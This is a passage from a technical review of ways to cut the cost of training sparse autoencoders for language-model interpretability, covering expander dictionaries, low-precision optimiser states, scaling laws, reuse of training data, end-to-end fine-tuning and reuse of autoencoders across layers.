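*Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (Mendoza-Smith, 2026) shrinks the decoder as well. Each decoder column has only *c* nonzero entries, in positions chosen at random before training, and the encoder is the decoder's transpose. The SAE therefore learns *c*·*M* weights instead of 2·*M*·*d*. It still scores every latent with TopK, but each score depends on only *c* coordinates of the activation.

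The next table compares the designs for 16,384 latents and 2,304-dimensional activations. The expander SAE has *c* = 115, or 5% of the coordinates, close to the densest setting that Mendoza-Smith tried on larger models.

| Design | Encoder weights | Decoder weights | FLOPs to score the latents of one token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SAE | 37.7 million | 37.7 million | 75.5 million |
| KronSAE, *m* = *n* = 4 | 18.9 million | 37.7 million | 37.8 million |
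| Product-key memory, *k* = 32 | 0.6 million | 37.7 million | 1.2 million |
| Expander SAE, *c* = 115 | shared with the decoder | 1.9 million | 3.8 million |

KronSAE and the product-key memory don't reduce decoder storage. The expander SAE does, but its decoder directions are much more restricted. If a feature's direction is spread evenly over *d* coordinates, a decoder column with *c* nonzero entries can reach a cosine similarity of at most $\sqrt{c/d}$ with it, which is 0.22 for *c* = 115 and *d* = 2,304. Sharing weights between the encoder and decoder also prevents them from differing, which Bricken and colleagues allowed by keeping separate matrices.

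The random positions are motivated by expander graphs, in which any small set of columns covers many different coordinates, so the columns overlap little. Mendoza-Smith proves that if the overlap is small enough and each column's weight is spread evenly enough, no two different codes with *k* active latents can give the same reconstruction. But the trained dictionaries did not come close to meeting these conditions, so the theorem does not apply to them.

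The main experiment used dictionaries of 4,096 latents with *k* = 64, trained on layer 3 of Pythia-70M, whose activations have 512 dimensions. Relative error in this table is the length of the reconstruction error divided by the length of the activation. Storage includes the positions of the nonzero entries.

| Dictionary | Storage | Relative error | Loss recovered | Dead latents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
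| Dense, separate encoder and decoder | 16.0 MiB | 0.342 | 94.7% | 0.6% |
| Dense, shared weights | 8.0 MiB | 0.388 | 93.7% | 0.3% |
| Expander, *c* = 200 | 6.3 MiB | 0.415 | 90.2% | 0.7% |
| Expander, *c* = 50 | 1.6 MiB | 0.489 | 85.9% | 0.3% |
| Expander, *c* = 7 | 0.24 MiB | 0.541 | 81.7% | 0.1% |

At *c* = 7, the decoder has 73 times fewer learned values than a dense one, but the squared error is roughly 2.5 times as large. At *c* = 200, the saving over a dense SAE with shared weights is small, because storing a position for each nonzero entry doubles the space. A program could regenerate the positions from a random seed instead of storing them.

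The expander encoder was slower than the dense encoder on an A10G GPU, although it needs 73 times fewer operations to score the latents. It processed about 1.80 million tokens per second at *c* = 7, compared with about 2.25 million for the dense encoder. Mendoza-Smith does not report training times. Training might not use less memory either, because the method defines a full-size weight matrix and blocks the gradient outside the chosen positions. Saving memory during training would require storing only the nonzero entries.

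In a control experiment that replaced the random positions with a few fixed sets shared among columns, the fraction of dead latents at *c* = 200 rose from 0.7% to 6.2%. Choosing the positions from a trained dense SAE gave a relative error of 0.363 at *c* = 200, compared with 0.415 for random positions. But this requires training the dense SAE first, so it saves storage afterwards and adds a second training run.

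The latents were about as interpretable as the dense SAE's at *c* = 200 but less interpretable at *c* = 7. Two language models rated 25 latents from each dictionary for coherence on a scale from 1 to 5, without being told which dictionary they came from. The average ratings were 3.59 for the dense SAE, 3.72 at *c* = 200 and 2.83 at *c* = 7. With so few latents, the difference between the first two is within the noise.

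All these SAEs were trained for about six passes over only 200,000 tokens. Mudide and colleagues' GPT-2 runs used about 4,000 times as many tokens. A dense SAE has many more weights to fit, so it may gain more from additional data, and the gap in error could widen. On layer 24 of Qwen2.5-3B, a dense SAE with 816 latents had a lower error than one with 16,384. Mendoza-Smith suggests that the activations there vary in fewer directions, but too little training data for the wide SAE would also explain the result.

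On the larger models, a small dense SAE often did better than an expander SAE with the same number of decoder weights. On layer 12 of Llama 3.2 1B, an expander SAE with 16,384 latents and *c* = 102 recovered 75.8% of the loss, while a dense SAE with 816 latents recovered 87.3%. The dense SAE has far fewer features, so this comparison concerns only reconstruction. On Pythia-70M, the expander SAE did better in the same comparison, by 10 to 21 percentage points.

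Mendoza-Smith attributes much of the gap on larger models to the encoder. He replaced it with orthogonal matching pursuit, an algorithm that adds one latent at a time and refits all the values after each addition. On the same layer of Llama, this shrank the gap from 6.0 to 0.7 points at *c* = 30, but only from 11.5 to 8.2 points at *c* = 102. The fastest version of the search he timed, on Pythia-70M at *c* = 7, was about 135 times slower than the encoder, so the method needs less storage but more time at inference.

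## Can wide dictionaries be trained in lower precision?

Factorised encoders leave most of the decoder's weights in place, and training also needs a gradient and two running averages for each weight. Storing these numbers in fewer bits saves memory without changing the SAE's design. The weights can be stored in 16 bits with almost no loss of quality. The running averages are harder to compress, because storing them in 8 bits makes the SAE much worse at reconstructing unusually large activations unless the optimiser rounds them in a particular way.

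### What fills the memory

An SAE with 1,048,576 latents on Gemma 2 2B, where *d* = 2,304, has about 4.83 billion weights in its two matrices. The table gives the memory needed for these weights during training and for the pre-activations of a batch of 4,096 tokens.

| Stored numbers | All in 32 bits | 16 bits, with 8-bit running averages |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 18 GiB | 9 GiB |
| Gradients | 18 GiB | 9 GiB |
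| Adam's two running averages | 36 GiB | 9 GiB |
| Pre-activations | 16 GiB | 8 GiB |
| Total | 88 GiB | 35 GiB |

An H100 GPU has about 79 GiB of usable memory, so the 32-bit version does not fit. Training time is less of an obstacle than memory. The interpretability company Goodfire trained a dictionary of this size in lower precision at 0.78 seconds per batch (*How far can you quantize sparse autoencoder training?*, 2026). At that speed, 500 million tokens would take about 27 hours.

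Actual memory use is higher than these totals because an ordinary training step keeps several arrays as large as the pre-activations. With 262,144 latents at 32-bit precision, Goodfire measured a peak of 49.57 GiB. Weights, gradients and running averages account for 18 GiB of that, and the remaining 31.6 GiB is nearly eight times the size of the pre-activations.

Some methods ease memory limits without lowering precision. Gao and colleagues split the dictionary across many GPUs, so each GPU needs less memory, but the total does not fall by much. EleutherAI's training library, *Sparsify transformers with SAEs and transcoders*, splits each batch into smaller pieces before the encoder, which shrinks the pre-activations but not the weights or the running averages.

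### How rounding loses small updates

For each weight, Adam keeps a running average *m* of the gradient *g* and another, *v*, of its square. With the usual settings,

$$m \leftarrow 0.9\,m + 0.1\,g, \qquad v \leftarrow 0.999\,v + 0.001\,g^2,$$

and the weight moves by an amount proportional to $m/\sqrt{v}$. Each step changes *v* by very little, so a coarse number format can round the change away.

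The 16-bit format bf16 covers about the same range as 32-bit numbers but with far fewer digits. Its values near 1 are 0.996, 1 and 1.008. Suppose *v*, Adam's running average of squared gradients, is 1 and the gradient is 0. The new *v* should be 0.999, but that rounds to 1, so *v* stays at 1 for as long as the gradient is 0. Later updates to the weight are then too small. NVIDIA's *mixed precision training* guide warns that keeping Adam's averages in bf16 is fragile in long runs, with effects ranging from slower convergence to divergence.

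An 8-bit integer format has only 256 levels, so it loses more to rounding. *Clean* (2026), a paper on optimisers for language models, describes stochastic rounding as the remedy. A value a tenth of the way from one level to the next rounds up 10% of the time and down otherwise. If ten successive updates each add a tenth of a level, rounding to the nearest level discards all ten, whereas stochastic rounding raises the stored value by one level on average. Each stored value is noisier, but the errors average to zero.

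### Eleven precision settings

Goodfire trained SAEs on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 18 of Qwen2.5-3B. The main comparison covered eleven precision settings, using BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents and an L0 of 100, trained on 500 million tokens.

Some settings also used 8-bit matrix products. According to PyTorch's *Quantized Training* documentation, the program converts both matrices to 8 bits just before multiplying them and keeps the result in 16 bits. It can use one scale for a whole matrix (tensorwise) or one for each row (rowwise). Rowwise scaling handles outliers better.

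Goodfire left the first token of every sequence and other special tokens out of training, then tested the SAEs on them. Activations on sequence-start tokens are about 14 times the ordinary length in Gemma 2 2B and 55 times in Qwen2.5-3B. The table gives each SAE's reconstruction error on Gemma's sequence-start tokens, divided by the error of the 32-bit SAE.

| Weights and products | Adam's running averages | Relative error | Training runs |
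|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit | 32-bit | 1.00 | 3 |
| 8-bit products, tensorwise | 16 bits or more | 0.98 | 1 |
| bf16 weights | 32-bit | 0.99 | 1 |
| 8-bit products, rowwise | 16 bits or more | 1.03 | 1 |
| 8-bit products, rowwise, more precise gradient | 16 bits or more | 1.05 | 1 |
| bf16 weights | bf16 | 1.22 | 1 |
| bf16 weights | 8-bit integer, stochastic rounding | 2.10 | 3 |
| bf16 weights | 8-bit integer | 23.5 | 3 |
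| bf16 weights | 4-bit integer | 24.4 | 3 |
| 8-bit products, rowwise | 8-bit integer | 30.9 | 3 |
| bf16 weights | 8-bit floating point | 65.7 | 3 |

Lower precision in the weights and products made almost no difference, although most of those settings were run only once. Lower precision in Adam's running averages made results worse. The number of bits does not fully explain this, because 8-bit floating point did worse than 4-bit integers. *Low-Precision Training of Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, points out that a simple conversion of Adam's averages to 8-bit floating point uses only part of the format's range. That may be why 8-bit floating point did worse here, but Goodfire did not test it.

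The damage from lower precision seems to depend on the size of the activations rather than on their novelty. One class of held-out tokens had smaller activations than ordinary tokens, and its error was 0.94 to 1.24 times the 32-bit error across all eleven settings. However, larger activations do not always mean more damage. With 8-bit averages, error on sequence-start tokens rose 23.5-fold in Gemma but only 5.6-fold in Qwen, where those activations are larger. Stochastic rounding kept the error within 2.2 times the 32-bit level on every affected class.

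Standard tests mostly did not detect this. Goodfire ran a sparse probing benchmark of 113 classification tasks, scored by AUROC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The 8-bit averages lowered the score by 0.0027 on Gemma and 0.0015 on Qwen, less than the spread between 32-bit runs that differed only in their random seed. The 4-bit averages lowered it by 0.0055 on Gemma and 0.0082 on Qwen, both statistically significant. The 8-bit averages caused no detectable loss for Gemma on RAVEL, which tests whether changing an SAE's latents changes the model's behaviour in the intended way.

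The benchmark did detect a loss of 0.0061 from 8-bit averages in Matryoshka SAEs, whose probing scores vary less between seeds. Their 8-bit error on the held-out tokens was 43 times the 32-bit error, and stochastic rounding removed 99% of the excess.

The sequence-start test is harsh because the SAEs never trained on those tokens. Researchers who exclude them from training often exclude them from analysis too, so a 23-fold error there may not matter to them. It matters more if they want the SAE to flag unusual inputs. Goodfire's runs do not show whether the damage would persist if training included the large activations. Excluding these activations may also have made the 8-bit products look safer, since the products never had to represent such outliers during training.

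Reconstruction of ordinary tokens also got worse, though by less. Explained variance was 0.806 with 8-bit averages and 0.815 in 32 bits. That is about 5% more reconstruction error, which Goodfire calls very slightly worse. By the scaling formula that Gao and colleagues fitted to GPT-4, making a dictionary about a third narrower would increase the error by the same amount. Stochastic rounding may recover some of this loss, but Goodfire does not report the explained variance with it.

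### Memory and time

At 262,144 latents, bf16 weights with 8-bit averages cut peak memory from 49.57 to 22.46 GiB and made each step 1.41 times faster. The FLOP count stayed the same, but each FLOP took less time.

The first attempt at training in lower precision saved no memory because a bug kept the largest array, the pre-activations, in 32 bits. The code held a few small quantities, such as biases, in full precision for safety, and combining any of them with the pre-activations converted the whole array to 32 bits. Converting the small quantities to lower precision before combining them halved peak memory and doubled the dictionary width that would fit.

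Recomputation is a separate way to save memory. The program processes the dictionary in blocks of 65,536 latents and recomputes each block's pre-activations when it needs them, instead of storing them until the backward pass. One block takes 0.5 GiB for 4,096 tokens in bf16. BatchTopK still picks its latents from the whole batch, so the training objective does not change, whereas splitting the batch by token would normally change which latents it keeps. All runs in the table used a batch of 4,096 tokens on one H100.

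| Latents | Weights / running averages | Recomputation | Peak memory | Seconds per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 262,144 | 32-bit / 32-bit | no | 49.57 GiB | 0.179 |
| 262,144 | bf16 / 8-bit integer | no | 22.46 GiB | 0.127 |
| 524,288 | bf16 / 8-bit integer | no | 44.63 GiB | 0.255 |
| 524,288 | bf16 / 8-bit integer | yes | 22.93 GiB | 0.354 |
| 1,048,576 | bf16 / bf16 | yes | 54.38 GiB | 0.801 |
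| 1,048,576 | bf16 / 8-bit integer | yes | 45.54 GiB | 0.802 |
| 1,048,576 | bf16 / 8-bit integer, stochastic rounding | yes | 45.54 GiB | 0.815 |
| 1,048,576 | 8-bit rowwise products / 8-bit integer | yes | 45.54 GiB | 0.843 |
| 1,048,576 | bf16 / 4-bit integer | yes | 77.25 GiB | 0.987 |

At 524,288 latents, recomputation halved the memory and made each step 39% slower. Without it, memory grows almost exactly in proportion to width, so a million latents would need about 89 GiB even with 8-bit averages. Stochastic rounding adds 1.6% to the step time and uses no extra memory.

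Two of the settings gave no benefit at a million latents. The 8-bit products used no less memory than bf16 products and were slightly slower. PyTorch's documentation says that 8-bit products run up to twice as fast when the matrices are large, but here converting the numbers apparently took more time than the faster products saved. The 4-bit averages take up about half the space of the 8-bit ones, but the software library expands both averages to 32 bits during each update, which adds 36 GiB to peak memory use. Goodfire regards this as a flaw that the library's developers could fix.

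The table also weakens the case for 8-bit averages. At a million latents, going from bf16 to 8-bit averages saves 9 GiB, or 16%, and no time, yet this step causes most of the damage on large activations. Goodfire ran a million-latent SAE with Gemma 2 2B on the same GPU and measured a peak of 56.50 GiB, about 11 GiB above the SAE alone. With bf16 averages the total would be about 65 GiB, which still fits. The 8-bit version is worth its risks mainly when a dictionary would not fit with bf16 averages. However, the bf16 result comes from one run, and NVIDIA's warning about long runs applies to it.

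The million-latent run lasted 200 steps, or about 820,000 tokens. It showed that the SAE fits in memory and how fast it trains. Goodfire did not measure the quality of any dictionary with more than 524,288 latents.

### When the threshold stops moving

Low precision caused a different problem in JumpReLU SAEs, which learn a threshold for each latent. Goodfire trained three with the same data and sparsity coefficient, aiming for 100 active latents per token (L0). The 32-bit SAE ended with 17, the one with 8-bit averages with 70, and the one with 8-bit averages and stochastic rounding with 86. All three missed the target, so the coefficient was poorly calibrated, but precision alone changed L0 fivefold. The change did not show up in the loss or trigger an error message. Reconstruction is not comparable between SAEs with such different L0, so Goodfire could not use this design to measure how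 precision affects quality.

The likely cause is that the thresholds hardly moved. A threshold's mean update was 1.04 times the learning rate with 32-bit averages and 0.078 times with 8-bit averages. Training normally raises the thresholds until few latents fire, so if the updates are lost to rounding, too many latents stay active. In a shorter test, L0 was 20 in 32 bits and 331 with 8-bit averages. Keeping 32-bit averages for the thresholds alone reduced it to 27. This takes very little memory, because a million thresholds need only 8 MiB for their two averages. The evidence for this explanation comes from one seed.

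### Whether the results carry over to wider dictionaries

Goodfire compared the precision settings at 32,768 latents and argues that the results should hold for wider dictionaries because probing scores stayed flat from 32,768 to 524,288 latents. This argument is weak because probing is the measure that failed to detect the damage.

In the same twelve SAEs, all trained with 8-bit averages and no stochastic rounding, the error on large activations rose steeply with width and training length. It was 8 times the error on ordinary tokens in the narrowest SAE with the least training, and over 5,000 times in one of the widest. Precision explains only part of this, because the ratio also rose in 32 bits, from 2.8 at 32,768 latents to 17 at 131,072. Goodfire trained no 32-bit SAEs alongside the twelve, so the effect of precision at large widths is unknown.

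Wider dictionaries could also be more sensitive to rounding. With an L0 of 100 and 4,096 tokens, a batch contains 409,600 activations. In a dictionary of 32,768 latents, the average latent fires about 12 times per batch. In one with 1,048,576 latents, at most 39% can fire, so most weights get no gradient from the reconstruction loss at each step. The optimizer's moving averages for those weights should then shrink slowly until the latent next fires, and coarse formats lose such small changes to rounding.

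Han, Yang and colleagues found a similar problem in language models when they stored the average *m* in 8 bits in *Q-Adam-mini*. The weights of the embedding layer, which holds one vector per vocabulary entry, became unstable, and stochastic rounding in that layer alone fixed this. An embedding vector gets a gradient only when its token appears, much as a latent does only when it fires. Han and colleagues kept *v* in 32 bits, using a compact form that takes under 1% of the memory. According to *Rounding in Preconditioner Space* (2026), *v* needs more care because the update divides by its square root, so a small rounding error in a *v* near zero can change the update a lot. The paper therefore applies stochastic rounding to the divisor rather than to *v* itself, and uses this method to store Adam's averages in 4 bits.

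There is little independent evidence on SAEs themselves. *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025) reports training Gated SAEs and transcoders in bf16 for all 18 layers of a language model, with each run taking about three hours on four of Google's TPU v4 chips. This shows that bf16 training is practical, but the project did not compare it with 32-bit training. Goodfire tested one layer in each of two small models and ran both models only in bf16, so its results do not measure the effect of rounding the subject model. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) applies a fixed SAE to a model before and after rounding the model's weights, and argues that a model can predict text almost as well after rounding even though the features the SAE finds change.

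## How short can training be?

Lower precision reduces the compute each training step uses, but total compute also depends on how many tokens the SAE trains on. Researchers either train to convergence, the point where reconstruction error stops improving, or fix a compute budget and look for the width and training length that give the lowest error within it.

### Convergence or a fixed budget

Gao and colleagues found that the number of tokens their TopK SAEs needed to converge grew roughly as $M^{0.6}$ on GPT-2 small and $M^{0.65}$ on GPT-4, where $M$ is the width. Doubling the width therefore takes about 1.5 times the tokens and, because the compute per token also doubles, about three times the compute. A dictionary ten times as wide takes 40 to 45 times the compute.

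This trend can't continue forever. Each token updates only *k* latents, so the number of tokens the average latent learns from falls as $M^{-0.4}$ on GPT-2 small, to about a third in a dictionary 16 times as wide. Gao and colleagues expect wide enough dictionaries to need more tokens than the trend predicts.

Templeton and colleagues varied the number of latents and training steps and found that the lowest loss for a given compute budget fell roughly as a power of that budget. As budgets grew, the best number of latents grew somewhat faster than the best number of steps. They used these results to set the length of their 34-million-latent run, in which 65% of the latents died. A run length that is efficient in terms of training loss can therefore still leave much of the dictionary unused.

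Gao and colleagues call the fixed-budget approach "arguably unprincipled" for SAEs because it compares errors across different widths. Ideally, they would stop training somewhere between the two points.

### How much compute a small drop in error is worth

For TopK SAEs on GPT-4, Gao and colleagues fitted the lowest error at each budget as

$$L(C) = 0.09 + 0.056\,C^{-0.084},$$

where *C* is the SAE's training compute as a fraction of GPT-4's pretraining compute. The 0.09 is a floor that extra compute does not lower. Doubling the compute shrinks the rest of the error by only 5.7%. If a method lowers the error from $L_1$ to $L_2$ at the same compute, the curve implies that it is worth multiplying the compute by

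$$\left(\frac{L_1-0.09}{L_2-0.09}\right)^{1/0.084}.$$

The table applies this formula at three budgets.

| Budget (*C*) | Error on the curve | Error 1% lower | Error 5% lower | Error 10% lower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁹ | 0.41 | 1.17× | 2.2× | 5.1× |
| 10⁻⁷ | 0.31 | 1.18× | 2.4× | 6.1× |
| 10⁻⁵ | 0.24 | 1.21× | 2.7× | 8.1× |

At the middle budget, a 5% increase in error is equivalent to having less than half the compute. Goodfire's 8-bit running averages raised error by about that much, so if the GPT-4 curve applied to Gemma 2 2B, they would have to more than double the training speed to make up for the added error.

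The conversion also magnifies noise, so a 1% difference between two runs, which could come from the random seed, looks like an 18% difference in compute. It also counts all reductions in error as equally useful. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) models SAEs on data that include multi-dimensional features, which a single direction cannot represent. In one regime of the model, the SAE learns far fewer features than it has latents. Extra width might then lower the error mainly by describing the same features in finer pieces.

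### Learning rate, schedule and batch size

The learning rate strongly affects how many tokens an SAE needs. When Gao and colleagues raised it at one width, the number of tokens to convergence fell from 7.9 billion to 2.0 billion. But the best rate for training to convergence was about a quarter of the best rate for a fixed budget, so reaching the lowest final error takes a longer run. The highest rate that still converged fell as $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the dictionary width, so it halves when the dictionary is four times as wide.

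Other changes to the optimiser saved less. Gao and colleagues tried several schedules that lower the learning rate during training and found no consistent reduction in tokens to convergence, although they still list scheduling among the likely improvements. Averaging the weights over recent steps let them use slightly higher learning rates with little drawback. On GPT-4 they had to limit the size of the gradients to keep training stable at high rates. This substantially changed the error at a fixed budget but not at convergence.

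Batch size followed the same pattern. With suitable settings, different batch sizes converged to about the same error, but the choice mattered a lot at a fixed budget. A run of 1.28 billion tokens makes 312,500 updates with a batch of 4,096 and fewer than 10,000 with a batch of 131,072. A larger batch uses the same FLOPs per token, but a short run may end before it has made enough updates.

### How many tokens, and how many different ones

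Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data*, varied the number of training tokens and the number of distinct activations separately, reusing stored activations when there were fewer of them than training tokens. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with *k* = 32 on layer 15 of Llama 3.1 8B. The table shows the best explained variance at each width and training length. The last column gives the smallest number of distinct activations needed to come within half a percentage point of the best result at 1.28 billion tokens.

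| Latents | 128 million tokens | 640 million | 1.28 billion | Distinct activations needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,000 | 63.9% | 65.2% | 65.3% | 20 million |
| 32,000 | 66.1% | 68.0% | 68.1% | 40 million |
| 64,000 | 66.5% | 70.0% | 70.3% | 80 million |
| 128,000 | 67.3% | 71.1% | 72.0% | 160 million |

Doubling the training length from 640 million tokens raised the explained variance by less than 0.1 percentage points for the two narrower dictionaries and by 0.9 points for the widest. At these lengths, extra compute helped more when used to widen the dictionary than to train longer. An SAE with 32,000 latents trained on 640 million tokens takes the same amount of arithmetic as one with 16,000 latents trained on 1.28 billion, but it explained 68.0% of the variance instead of 65.3%. Each setting had only one run, so the smallest differences may be noise.

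Reusing activations worked well up to a point. Koriagin and colleagues estimate how many fresh activations a reused set is worth:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = U\Big[1 + R^*\big(1-e^{-R/R^*}\big)\Big],$$

where *U* is the number of distinct activations, *R* is the number of repeat passes, and $R^*$ sets how quickly repetition loses its value. In their fit, $R^*$ is about 24 at 16,000 latents and 8 at 128,000, so wider dictionaries benefit less from repetition. For the narrowest dictionary, 20 million activations used 64 times are worth about 466 million fresh ones.

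Reusing activations reduces storage for a 1.28-billion-token run from 9.5 TiB to 153 GiB for the narrowest dictionary and to 1.2 TiB for the widest. It also reduces harvesting for a researcher who would otherwise stream activations for a single SAE. If harvesting takes about 7 GFLOPs per token and SAE training is dense, reuse would lower total arithmetic about 8.5-fold for the narrowest dictionary and 1.8-fold for the widest, though Koriagin and colleagues did not time whole runs. A team that already shares stored activations between many SAEs would mainly save disk space.

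At three of the four widths, however, the tolerance of half a point exceeds the gain from doubling the training length from 640 million tokens. With a tolerance of a quarter of a point, three of the four widths needed twice as many distinct activations when training for 640 million tokens.

In runs of 640 million tokens, the number of distinct activations needed depended on the measure of quality. Sparse probing scores barely changed with this number and were near their best with 20 million. Automated interpretability scores came close to their best at 40 million for 16,000 latents, but only at 160 million for 32,000 and 64,000. Feature absorption increased with more distinct activations at the two larger sizes.

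Goodfire's probing scores also stayed flat between 114 and 909 million training tokens. But Gao and colleagues found that probing results on GPT-4 kept improving throughout training. Their probes covered 61 classification datasets and used a different score, so flat probing results on small models may not hold for large ones.

Rare features are the most likely to suffer from short training or heavy reuse of activations. If a feature appears on one token in 100 million and tokens are independent, a set of 20 million activations has an 82% chance of not containing it, however often training repeats the set. The feature would appear about 13 times in 1.28 billion fresh tokens. Missing it would barely change explained variance. Rare features also need a wider dictionary. Templeton and colleagues, quoted in the forum post *domain specific saes*, expected that finding a latent for a concept that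 appears once in a billion tokens would take a dictionary with about a billion live latents.

### Fine-tuning on the model's predictions

End-to-end training penalises changes in the subject model's predictions as well as reconstruction error. It runs the subject model with and without the reconstruction and adds to the loss the KL divergence between the two sets of next-token probabilities, which measures how much they differ.

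In *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, Karvonen (2025) estimates that the extra passes in end-to-end training quadruple the subject model's compute. The model also has to run to its last layer, and several SAEs can't share the same harvested activations. For six SAEs at the middle layer, he estimates a total of up to 48 times the usual harvesting compute.

Karvonen trains on reconstruction error as usual and adds the KL term only for the last 25 million tokens. The loss in this stage is

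$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\|x-\hat{x}\|_2^2 + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big),$$

where α is reset for every batch to make the two terms equal. The total therefore stays on the scale of the reconstruction loss, and the researcher doesn't have to retune the sparsity penalty or choose a new coefficient.

This stage removed 20 to 50% of the extra prediction loss that the reconstruction causes. On Gemma 2 2B, with 65,000 latents and 500 million tokens in total, it matched or beat full end-to-end training at *k* = 40, 80 and 160 in about half the time. At *k* = 20 it did worse and had not fully converged.

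The 25 million tokens in this short stage take about 4.5 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs, based on Karvonen's estimate of the extra passes and the dense SAE formula. This adds about 18% to the arithmetic of ordinary training on streamed activations from layer 12, or about 45% if the activations were already computed for other SAEs.

Improving predictions did not reliably improve the latents. Fine-tuning improved ReLU SAEs on sparse probing and RAVEL but made them worse at removing a spurious correlation from a classifier. The changes for TopK SAEs were smaller and less consistent. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored notably lower on several of the tests, including absorption, despite similar prediction loss. Karvonen suggests that this may be partly because KL training requires unshuffled text.

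*Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders* (Chen, Engels and Tegmark, 2025) freezes the SAE and adapts the language model instead. It adds a product of two thin matrices to each weight matrix in the adapted layers and trains only these additions, again on KL divergence. The method can adapt every layer when the SAE uses TopK, but with JumpReLU it adapts only the layers after the SAE, because changes to earlier layers would alter the number of active latents.

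In Karvonen's comparison on Gemma 2 2B, fine-tuning the SAE did slightly better than adapting every layer of the model and much better than adapting only the later ones. Adapting layers also slightly changes the model being studied. Adding other small corrections to fine-tuning gained almost nothing more, and a rank-two correction to the SAE's weights captured over half of the benefit. Much of the damage to predictions after ordinary training seems to come from a simple error that a short extra training stage can fix.

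### Dictionaries made of stored activations

Leask, Nanda and Al Moubayed (2025), in *Inference-Time Decomposition of Activations (ITDA)*, dispense with gradient descent. Their dictionary consists of activations from the subject model, each scaled to length one. ITDA processes each new activation as follows:

1. Matching pursuit picks the dictionary entry that best matches the activation, subtracts its contribution, and repeats on what remains until it has used the allowed number of entries.
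2. If the squared error is still above a threshold, ITDA adds the activation itself to the dictionary.

Suppose the dictionary contains only (1, 0), each token may use one entry, and the threshold is a squared error of 1. The activation (3, 4) leaves an error of 16, so ITDA adds its direction, (0.6, 0.8), to the dictionary. ITDA then approximates the next activation, (3.4, 3.7), as 5 times the new entry. This leaves an error of only 0.25, so ITDA adds nothing. The researcher chooses the threshold, which determines the dictionary's width.

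Leask and colleagues report that ITDA needs about a million tokens, compared with hundreds of millions for an SAE, and about 1% of the training time. Its reconstructions harmed predictions about as much as an SAE's or slightly more on Pythia models, and substantially more on Gemma 2. The two methods had comparable automated interpretability scores.

With 32 active entries, matching pursuit compares each activation with the whole dictionary 32 times. This takes 64·*M*·*d* FLOPs per token, about five times as many as a dense SAE training step. Training on a million tokens would still take about 94 times less arithmetic than dense SAE training on 500 million, but only 16 times less than training with sparse kernels. The real saving is somewhat larger because the dictionary starts small.

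For very large subject models, the main saving is in harvesting activations. Running Llama 3.1 405B to its middle layer takes about 400 GFLOPs per token, roughly 16 times a dense training step for an SAE with 131,072 latents. This saving let Leask and colleagues build dictionaries for this model and the 70-billion-parameter version, both larger than any model that had open SAEs at the time. Analysing text with these dictionaries takes more compute than with an SAE, whose encoder scores the dictionary only once per token. Each dictionary entry is also a whole activation, so it probably mixes several features.

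### More inference per token, fewer tokens

BeFOND, the method in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, also has no encoder, but it does learn its dictionary. For each token, it gives each latent a probability of being on and refines these probabilities over several steps. A latent's probability rises if its decoder direction matches the unexplained part of the activation, and falls if other latents already account for what it would explain.

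BeFOND's learning rule is designed to help rare features. In plain gradient descent, a latent that fires on one token in 10,000 gets updates that are on average a thousand times smaller than those of a latent that fires on one token in ten. BeFOND rescales each latent's updates by how often it expects that latent to fire, so rare and common latents learn at about the same rate. On synthetic data, it recovered rare features with few misses or false positives.

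On layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, a BeFOND dictionary with 524,000 latents, trained on about 6 million tokens, matched Gemma Scope's JumpReLU SAEs on sparse probing. The Gemma Scope SAEs were trained on 8 billion tokens, about 1,300 times as many. BeFOND's scores kept improving as the dictionary widened from 16,000 latents, while the other methods' scores mostly levelled off.

Each BeFOND inference step computes a reconstruction and compares the error with every decoder direction. This takes about 4·*M*·*d* FLOPs per token, a third of a dense SAE training step. Not counting dictionary updates, BeFOND could run about 4,000 inference steps per token before it used as many FLOPs as dense SAE training on 8 billion tokens. The limit would be about 670 steps if the SAE used sparse kernels.

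But comparing against 8 billion tokens favors BeFOND, since probing scores on small models level off early. If an SAE trained on 114 million tokens probed just as well, as Goodfire's results suggest, BeFOND would need only 19 times fewer tokens. It would then break even at about 57 inference steps against dense training and about 10 against sparse kernels. It would still save on harvesting activations, but every later use of the dictionary would also need the repeated inference.

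## Can a trained autoencoder be reused instead of trained again?

A trained SAE can often be reused. An SAE trained on a base language model usually reconstructs the activations of the chat model fine-tuned from it about as well as an SAE trained on the chat model. One SAE can also be used for several neighbouring layers, which roughly halves the compute but increases reconstruction error. Most tests of reuse measure reconstruction, but a reused SAE can reconstruct activations well without having a latent for anything the model learned in later training.

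The three main places to reuse a trained autoencoder are another layer of the same model, a fine-tuned version of the model, and another checkpoint (a copy saved during training). Reuse works only if the new activations point in similar directions to those the autoencoder was trained on. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the activations at neighbouring layers are mostly the same if that output is small. Fine-tuning starts from the base model's weights and often changes them little. Neighbouring checkpoints differ only by the weight updates between them, although these can be large early in training.

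### One autoencoder for several layers

The simplest way to reuse an SAE across layers is to copy its weights and continue training on the new layer's activations. Ghilardi, Belotti and colleagues (2024), in *Group-SAE*, report that this works from earlier to later layers and in reverse. In their earlier experiments, an SAE reconstructed distant layers worse than nearby ones, and reconstruction got worse as the angle between the layers' activations increased.

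Group-SAE trains one SAE for a whole group of layers and uses that angle to choose the groups. For two activations *x* and *y*, the angular distance is

$$d(x,y)=\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\frac{x\cdot y}{\|x\|\,\|y\|},$$

which is 0 for identical directions, 0.5 for perpendicular ones and 1 for opposite ones. For example, (3, 4) and (4, 3) are 16° apart, a distance of 0.09. The method works as follows:

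1. Compute the average angular distance between every pair of layers on 10 million tokens.
2. Start with each layer as its own group, and repeatedly merge the two groups whose most distant layers are closest together.
3. For each number of groups, take the largest distance inside each group and average these values. The paper calls the result AMAD, for average maximum angular distance.
4. Choose the smallest number of groups with an AMAD below 0.2.

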